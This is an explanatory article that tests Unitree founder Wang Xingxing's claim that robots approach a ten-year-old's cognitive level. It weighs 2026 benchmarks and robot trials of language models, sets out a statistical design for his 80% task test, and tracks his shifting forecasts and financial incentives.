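Children usually understand by four or five that other people can hold false beliefs. They know that a boy will look for his chocolate where he left it, even if his mother has moved it without his knowledge. By ten, most can follow what one person thinks another person thinks. They can plan several steps ahead, for example by reading a recipe through and taking the butter out early, though planning keeps improving into the teens. They also learn rules from few examples. After two or three rounds of an unfamiliar card game, a ten-year-old can often work out which cards win without a full explanation.

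### Questions that people find easy

Language models are far better than a ten-year-old at formal reasoning. They have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest, and AI has contributed to computer-checked advances on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Piaget would have expected a mind capable of this to have mastered concrete reasoning years earlier.

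Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues checked whether that holds for AI in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They started from elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, divided the skills involved into 23 narrow types, and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was simple, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a failure would look absurd. The test has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

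The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when the researchers required a model to be right on repeated tries and on all the versions in a family. Small error rates add up here, as they do over the steps of a household job.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. If anything, the scores understate the models' ability, because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had already failed. The researchers also compared the models with people in general, so the scores don't show what age the models match.

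Models have more or less caught up with ordinary adults on everyday reasoning in text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The developers wrote on the test's website that these people beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed that sentence out.

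Models can also do well on some tests of perception. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of these relational questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. Its lead was larger on questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, at 85.6% to 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions, but it suggests that the mistakes with steaming mugs and neon letters come from a narrower problem than a poor sense of space, perhaps missing small details.

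A model can also give correct answers without thinking like a person, let alone a child. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with people's, using experiments from 100 published papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer one of the strongest models, matched people least closely in physical reasoning. Its answers accounted for about a third of the variation in people's answers in experiments with images and a quarter in those with video. These figures measure resemblance rather than correctness, but saying that a model "thinks like a ten-year-old" is a claim about resemblance.

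### GPT-6 on a Unitree robot

At a conference for Unitree's partners in Hangzhou on October 22, 2026, Wang showed what one of his company's G1 robots could do when connected to the language model GPT-6. According to China.com's *王兴兴：最快明年机器人就能整理房间* (2026), the robot played Chinese chess and gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. It also cleaned its brushes while painting and navigated unfamiliar indoor spaces on its own. Wang said that his team had only written prompts, or instructions in ordinary language, and had done no further training or complex programming.

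If so, the model was using general knowledge in a body that nobody had specially trained it to operate. Other teams do train the model for the job. *HITCH* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on examples of five basic tasks before it had a real G1 carry a box. Wang's shortcut is plausible, because other people have had similar results with simpler machines. Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the painting was very good after five iterations.

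A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once, but not how often it fails. Wang said that GPT-6 had solved part of the planning and navigation but that physical contact, the weakness he had described in August, still needed work. 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026) reports that he called aligning the model's inputs and outputs with the real robot the central challenge. In a board game, the model can choose an excellent move and still have trouble putting the piece on the right square.

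The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra reports success rates for a real G1 from very few trials. The robot picked up an object and dropped it in the right place in two of three attempts, and it turned, walked to a target and stopped in all three. A single handling trial took over an hour, and the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating. Almost any ten-year-old could move the object in a few seconds, though few could solve the mathematics problems that GPT-6 can.

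### Ten tasks in new rooms

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a larger test of the same combination. Language models controlled a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included finding and playing a checkmate in one move, adding a number on an abacus, watering plants and loading a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could save notes and programs. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, layout and lighting, starting each one with only its saved files.

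GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at the abacus, at playing a melody on a toy piano, or at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

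The failures were in chores that many families give to a ten-year-old. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. But the conveyor task also requires precision, so the models do not simply think well and handle things badly. Cloth and a crowded rack may be especially hard to handle when the robot can see them only through a head camera.

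RoboColiseum, another simulated test, showed a similar division between abilities. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models easily beat specialized robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best specialized policy at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly with both hands once the instructions told it to hold the handles, which a ten-year-old who recognized the pot would almost certainly know to do without being told.

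### Learning from a few tries

The Artificial Analysis test also included practice episodes, which are relevant because ten-year-olds learn well from practice. The models' networks don't change during these episodes. The models learn by taking notes, and they lose anything they didn't write down when the next session starts.

Keeping notes can help a language model control a robot. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model keep a written description of how its robot's parts move and correct it with experience. The model completed 75% of trials on four real-robot tasks, compared with 25% for the same model with its ordinary control software. When it kept its updates from one trial to the next, it needed 29 to 53% fewer rounds of planning for its fifth success than for its first. This is fast learning for robotics, where training often takes thousands of attempts.

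Memory within a session matters too. In RoboColiseum, the robot put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of what it had already done, but in only two when that record was removed. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

What the models learn doesn't carry over well to other tasks. In the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model studied recorded demonstrations and wrote its own guide to each task. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. But on a different set of tasks, it succeeded least often in the group without demonstrations, where it had to rely on a guide written for other tasks. With one pair of real robot hands, the model failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After a person wrote out the grasping movements, it succeeded in all three. A ten-year-old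 can adapt what she learned with one dishwasher to another, and she can grasp an object without being told how to move her fingers.

This probably means the robots are worse than a ten-year-old at learning physical tasks from a few tries. But the tests don't separate learning from skill at handling objects, so a robot that had learned exactly how to load the laundry might still fail by dropping it.

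### "Cognitive" as acting sensibly in a new situation

Dong-A Ilbo's reading is easier to defend if "cognitive ability" means the good sense to do the right thing in an unfamiliar situation, rather than the ability to pass a reasoning test. Psychologists have often meant something close to this by intelligence. Wang's own statements give this reading some support. He named weak generalization as an obstacle in February, and in August he described the breakthrough he was waiting for as the moment when robots can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). On this definition, mathematical brilliance matters little, and "ten" is not obviously too low.

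An evaluation of GPT-6 Astra comes close to testing the cognitive reading. The model controlled a simulated robot in a one-bedroom apartment and was given only a need to meet, such as breakfast before the resident leaves. It had no demonstrations, and the clock kept running while it reasoned.

The model usually identified the right task but often carried it out badly. It opened the refrigerator to put the milk away, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While tidying a desk, the robot knocked things onto the floor with its arm and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. At an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing a handle that needed to be turned, until the sink overflowed. When an egg was frying, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but each decision took several seconds, and the burner went off about 90 seconds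 too late, after the egg had charred.

Many ten-year-olds leave the refrigerator open, and some burn eggs, but if pushing a tap didn't work, most would try turning it or at least shout for help well before the water reached the floor. By this standard, the robot performed below the level of a ten-year-old, and its handling of the tap suggests it was well below.

The same evaluation also has a good example of the opposite. A real two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the flower and the arm holding it blocked that wrist camera's view of the vase's mouth. The model moved its free arm until the other wrist camera had a view of the opening, then put the flower in. Nobody had shown it this move, which human operators rarely demonstrate because they can look at the scene themselves. A ten-year-old solves the same problem when she leans sideways to see past her own hand.

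The apartment runs were few, and newer models are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across 16 real two-armed tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an evaluation company ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. The October failures may already be out of date, although these gains are mostly in handling and don't show whether the newer model would remember the refrigerator.

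They still help in judging Wang's remark, because he made it more than six months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. His robots are unlikely to have shown better sense in an unfamiliar home in February than this one did in October. Under the best version of the cognitive reading, "ten" is therefore too high for the robots he was talking about, but under the literal version, which concerns language and reasoning, it is much too low for any robot with a current language model.

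## Wang's 80 percent test and his forecasts

When Wang speaks to engineers and investors, he usually measures robots by what share of tasks they can do in an unfamiliar place. He sets the threshold at 80% and calls reaching it the "ChatGPT moment" of embodied AI, after the chatbot that brought language models to the general public in late 2022. He has given several different dates for when this will happen.

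### From a bottle of water to 80 percent

At the World Robot Conference in August 2025, Wang described the breakthrough as a robot in an unfamiliar place following its owner's instructions and smoothly handing a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group, according to *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025). tech360.tv (2025) reported cleaning a room as a second example. Delivering the water is harder than it sounds because the robot has to identify the right person, move through the group and let go of the bottle at the right moment. But a company could train a robot for this single task and little else.

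By November 2025 Wang was using a percentage as his test instead of the errand. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* reported that he told a forum in Shanghai that a humanoid would have to carry out about 80% of the tasks people gave it, in speech or writing, in an unfamiliar setting. By the spring of 2026 he had changed this to 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). He has kept to that version since, although Caijing's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026) reports that on October 22 he spoke of 80% of the "main tasks".

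The second percentage makes the test easier in one way, even though it sounds like an extra demand. A robot could pass by doing exactly 80% of tasks in 80% of homes and none in the rest, for an overall success rate of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A robot that did 79% of tasks in every home would fail, even though most families would rather own it.

### What the wording leaves open

Wang does not appear to have published a list of tasks. A company that wrote its own list could include putting a banana on a plate, which every model managed in one November test, and leave out laundry. It could also choose which tasks count as "main tasks."

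The number of attempts matters just as much. A robot that succeeds half the time on a single try would complete 87.5% of tasks with three independent tries at each. Wang sets no time limit either, so a robot that took over an hour to move one object, as a G1 running GPT-6 Astra did, could still pass.

What counts as success is also unclear. A robot might clear the table but break a glass, or load the dishwasher only after the resident has explained how the door opens. Failures differ in severity, but leaving a sock on the floor and leaving the gas on would each count as one failed task.

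The word "unfamiliar" is also vague. In August 2026 Wang spoke of an unfamiliar household, according to *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says* by Baptista, Park and Chen. Chen Yuelin's transcript of the same speech has the broader word 场景 ("settings"), which could include offices and workshops. Unitree trained its tidying robot mainly in one meeting room. A second meeting room with the same chairs would technically be unfamiliar, but far easier for the robot than a stranger's kitchen.

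### Running it as a trial

An independent laboratory could settle most of these points in advance. For example, it could write a list of household tasks, randomly pick 100 homes that the developer has never seen, and give the robot one randomly chosen task in each. The robot would get one attempt within a time limit, and a referee from outside the company would decide whether it succeeded.

If the robot succeeds 90 times in 100, its true success rate could be somewhat lower or higher than 90%, because it may have been lucky or unlucky. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, and a standard one for success rates is the Wilson interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. For 90 successes, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. That whole range is above 80%, so the result supports the claim that the robot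 can do at least 80% of the tasks. For 85 successes, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the true rate might be below 80%.

The lowest share of successes that puts the whole interval above 80% is

0.8 + 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of attempts. With 100 attempts this comes to 87.8%, so the robot needs 88 successes. A score of 72 or lower would rule out a true rate of 80%, and anything from 73 to 87 would leave the matter undecided. With 1,000 attempts, 82.5% would be enough.

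The Artificial Analysis test is the closest so far to such a trial. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes in new simulated rooms. The same calculation gives a range of about 51% to 70%, well short of 80%, even though the model had practiced each task in other rooms.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts in one home are not, because a shiny black worktop that confuses the robot's camera may ruin every kitchen task. A common correction for this is

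effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts in each home, and ρ (rho) is how strongly results in the same home are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the laboratory used five homes with 20 attempts in each, and ρ were 0.2, the 100 attempts would provide as much information as about 21 independent ones. With 90 successes, the lower end of the interval would then be about 70%. With the same ρ, even thousands of attempts in a single home would provide no more information than five independent ones.

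Testing the version with two percentages takes more work. The laboratory might set 20 tasks in each of 100 homes, count a home as passed if the robot completed at least 16, and require at least 88 homes to pass. A robot whose true success rate was exactly 80% in every home would reach 16 in about 63% of homes, so it would fail. A robot with a true rate of 90% would reach 16 in about 96% of homes and would very probably pass. At ten minutes a task, one robot would need a little over eight 40-hour weeks to make the 2,000 attempts, which a company of Unitree's size could easily manage.

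### A percentage or an age

A claim to have passed the 80% test can be disproved once the tasks and homes are specified. Wang's comparison to "the level of a ten-year-old" is harder to test as he worded it, because he didn't name an ability, so no particular result could disprove it. If someone found a task that children can do and robots can't, a defender of the comparison could reply that Wang meant something else.

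The comparison to a ten-year-old is still much easier to grasp, since few people can judge whether 80% is good. A robot with that success rate would fail twice a day in a household with ten daily jobs. That is poor for an appliance, though ChatGPT also made many mistakes when it became popular.

The two measures could be combined by also giving the laboratory's tasks to children of different ages, so that the robot's score would have a real age equivalent for household work. Most ten-year-olds could probably do 80% of ordinary chores in a strange home if they could ask where things were. Wang says robots can't do this yet, so by his own preferred measure they are below a ten-year-old at housework.

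### The forecasts

Wang's forecasts concern different events and are easy to confuse. The software breakthrough, when a robot first passes the 80% test, should come earliest. Large-scale commercial use also requires cheap production, repair services and willing customers, and use in ordinary homes may take even longer.

Accounts of the August 2025 conference also differ. According to The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says*, Wang said the field seemed to be "one to three years" away from its equivalent of ChatGPT. tech360.tv reports one or two years, or perhaps two to three. Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, gives three to five years in one place and one to three in another. Wang spoke both on stage and to reporters, so he may have given several answers. Liu and Qiao's range of one to five years covers all these estimates.

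The later forecasts are better documented. On April 29, 2026, Wang expected the breakthrough in two to three years, according to Eastmoney's *具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望在未来两到三年内实现* (2026). In July he gave two to three years as the earliest date, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026), while the headline of the blog post on his CCTV interview that month put robots in homes five to ten years away. He was more optimistic in October, first at an industry fair in Shanghai, as China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reported, and then at Unitree's own conference on October 22, according to 胡's *七个交易日累计涨幅超65%，宇树科技提示风险* (2026).

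| Date | Software breakthrough | Large-scale commercial use | Robots in homes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1 to 5 years | – | – | Liu and Qiao |
| February 2026 | – | 3 to 5 years, at most 10 | – | TechNode |
| April 2026 | 2 to 3 years | – | – | Eastmoney |
| July 2026 | 2 to 3 years at the earliest | – | 5 to 10 years | TechNews; the blog post for homes |
| August 2026 | 2 to 3 years if fast, 5 or 10 if slow | – | Possibly the same forecast | Chen Yuelin's transcript |
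| Mid-October 2026 | 1 to 2 years | – | – | China Daily |
| October 22, 2026 | 1 to 2 years if fast, 2 to 3 if slow | – | Tidying a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | 胡; Caijing for homes |
| November 2026 | Close, no date | – | – | China.com |

His March prediction about the 100 meters belongs in none of these columns.

Wang's August 2026 forecast is ambiguous about whether it refers to robots entering homes or to the software they need. In Chen Yuelin's transcript, he asks when general-purpose robots will enter people's lives and homes, names weak generalization as the obstacle, and then says he hopes for two to three years, or perhaps five or ten. Baptista and colleagues took this as a forecast about software, as did Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, also noted that a year earlier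 Wang had expected the breakthrough within five years at the latest. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* objected that the range would fit almost any outcome. The objection is fair, because only a breakthrough before August 2028 or none by August 2036 would fall outside the range.

Wang pushed back his forecast for the breakthrough, then brought it forward. In August 2025 he expected it between 2026 and 2030, in August 2026 between 2028 and 2036, and on October 22 between 2027 and 2029. For most of 2026 he kept saying it was "two to three years" away, so the predicted date kept moving later. GPT-6 led him to change his forecast in October. He said in Shanghai that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so had been "not believing in AI enough", and that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might remove the remaining obstacles.

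The February forecast concerns large-scale commercial use, so it can't be compared directly with October's. If a robot passed the 80% test in 2028 and companies bought robots in large numbers from 2030, both forecasts would be right.

The dates for some of his older forecasts have passed. In April 2024 he predicted a large AI model for general-purpose robots by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. Companies released models described that way, but none generalizes as well as he now requires. In June 2025 he expected humanoids in factories the following year, and possibly in households on a large scale, according to Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025). Factories are running pilots, but he was wrong about households. He has done better on movement. In April 2026 he expected a robot to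 break the human sprint record within two or three months, and one did in August, a few weeks late.

One household forecast is still open. *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Wang predicted robots would acquire general abilities, such as tidying rooms, within a year or two. In October he gave almost the same date for that job, the end of 2026 or 2027.

Wang's explanation of what is missing has changed more than his dates. In August 2025, according to tech360.tv, he considered the training data sufficient and the AI models inadequate. By April 2026 he thought that embodied AI probably had no fundamental technical problems left, and that high-quality data was extremely scarce. Because his view of the obstacle is still changing, he can't be very sure how long it will take to overcome.

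Other people in the industry give similar dates. Wang He, the founder of rival company Galbot, told Baptista and colleagues that he expected the breakthrough, which he defined as robots doing about 70 to 80% of everyday tasks without special training, by 2028. Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, said in July that the breakthrough might be two to five years away, according to KrASIA's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away* (2026). Chen expected trials to dominate through 2027 and commercial deployment to follow by 2030.

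### Who buys the robots

For now, most buyers don't need a robot that can pass the test. KrASIA reported that research and education brought in 74% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, while industrial customers brought in 9%. Universities often buy humanoids because the software is unfinished and their researchers want to work on it, so rising sales to laboratories are poor evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

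Newer figures divide revenue by product, not by customer. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, according to *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元* (张, 2026). If industry's share stayed at 9% for the whole year, industrial customers spent about 78 million yuan (roughly $11 million) on Unitree's humanoids. In late October 2026, the robots were still used mainly for commercial shows and research, with no large-scale use in production, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026).

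The February forecast of three to five years therefore depends on a different kind of customer as well as better software. Wang said on October 22 that Unitree makes tens of thousands of robots a year, but that putting robots in many factories, shopping centers and homes would take at least ten million.

### What Wang stands to gain

Wang is Unitree's controlling shareholder, so he benefits financially from excitement about robots. When he gave his forecast of one to five years in August 2025, he also told reporters that the company had begun preparing to list its shares. But he has reasons to be modest too. Investors remember missed deadlines, and if the whole industry is waiting for better AI, Unitree's small sales to factories look less like its own failure.

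Wang was cautious even before the share sale, when his forecasts should have been boldest if they simply followed it. In February 2026, a month before the stock exchange accepted Unitree's application, he allowed up to ten years for large-scale use. He was cautious again on August 20, the day after trading began. Georg Stieler, the robotics consultant, told Baptista and colleagues that Wang was "notably sober" compared with the mood around him. Wang's February and August statements deserve more trust than his others because enthusiasm would have been easier.

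Wang's October forecasts deserve more suspicion. Unitree's shares had fallen from 845 yuan at the end of their first day to around 400 by October 15, and then rose by more than 65% in seven trading days. The forecasts match the timing of that recovery only loosely, since the shares were still falling after the Shanghai speech and began to recover before the one on October 22. Caixin's *宇树科技七日狂飙65%触发异动 公司提示风险* (2026) reports another likely cause, JPMorgan's upgrade of the shares from "underweight" to "overweight". According to 张, Unitree said that neither Wang nor its other directors and senior managers had traded its shares during the three days of unusual price rises that ended on October 26.

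Unitree was more cautious than its founder. In its October 26 risk notice, the company warned that humanoid robots were at an early commercial stage and that it would take time to prove that physical AI could move from demonstrations to large-scale use. It added that its shares traded at 465 times its annual earnings, against an industry average of about 39. Companies write such notices defensively, but this one came only four days after Wang had forecast a breakthrough in as little as one year.

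His new enthusiasm also suits a company that sells robot bodies. If OpenAI's next model can run any robot, Unitree could benefit from a breakthrough it did not have to make. Yet Unitree is also spending heavily on its own models. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that the company's research costs reached 127 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier, and contributed to a 17% fall in net profit. This spending is reasonable evidence that Wang believes a breakthrough is coming, but it does little to show whether he has the date right.
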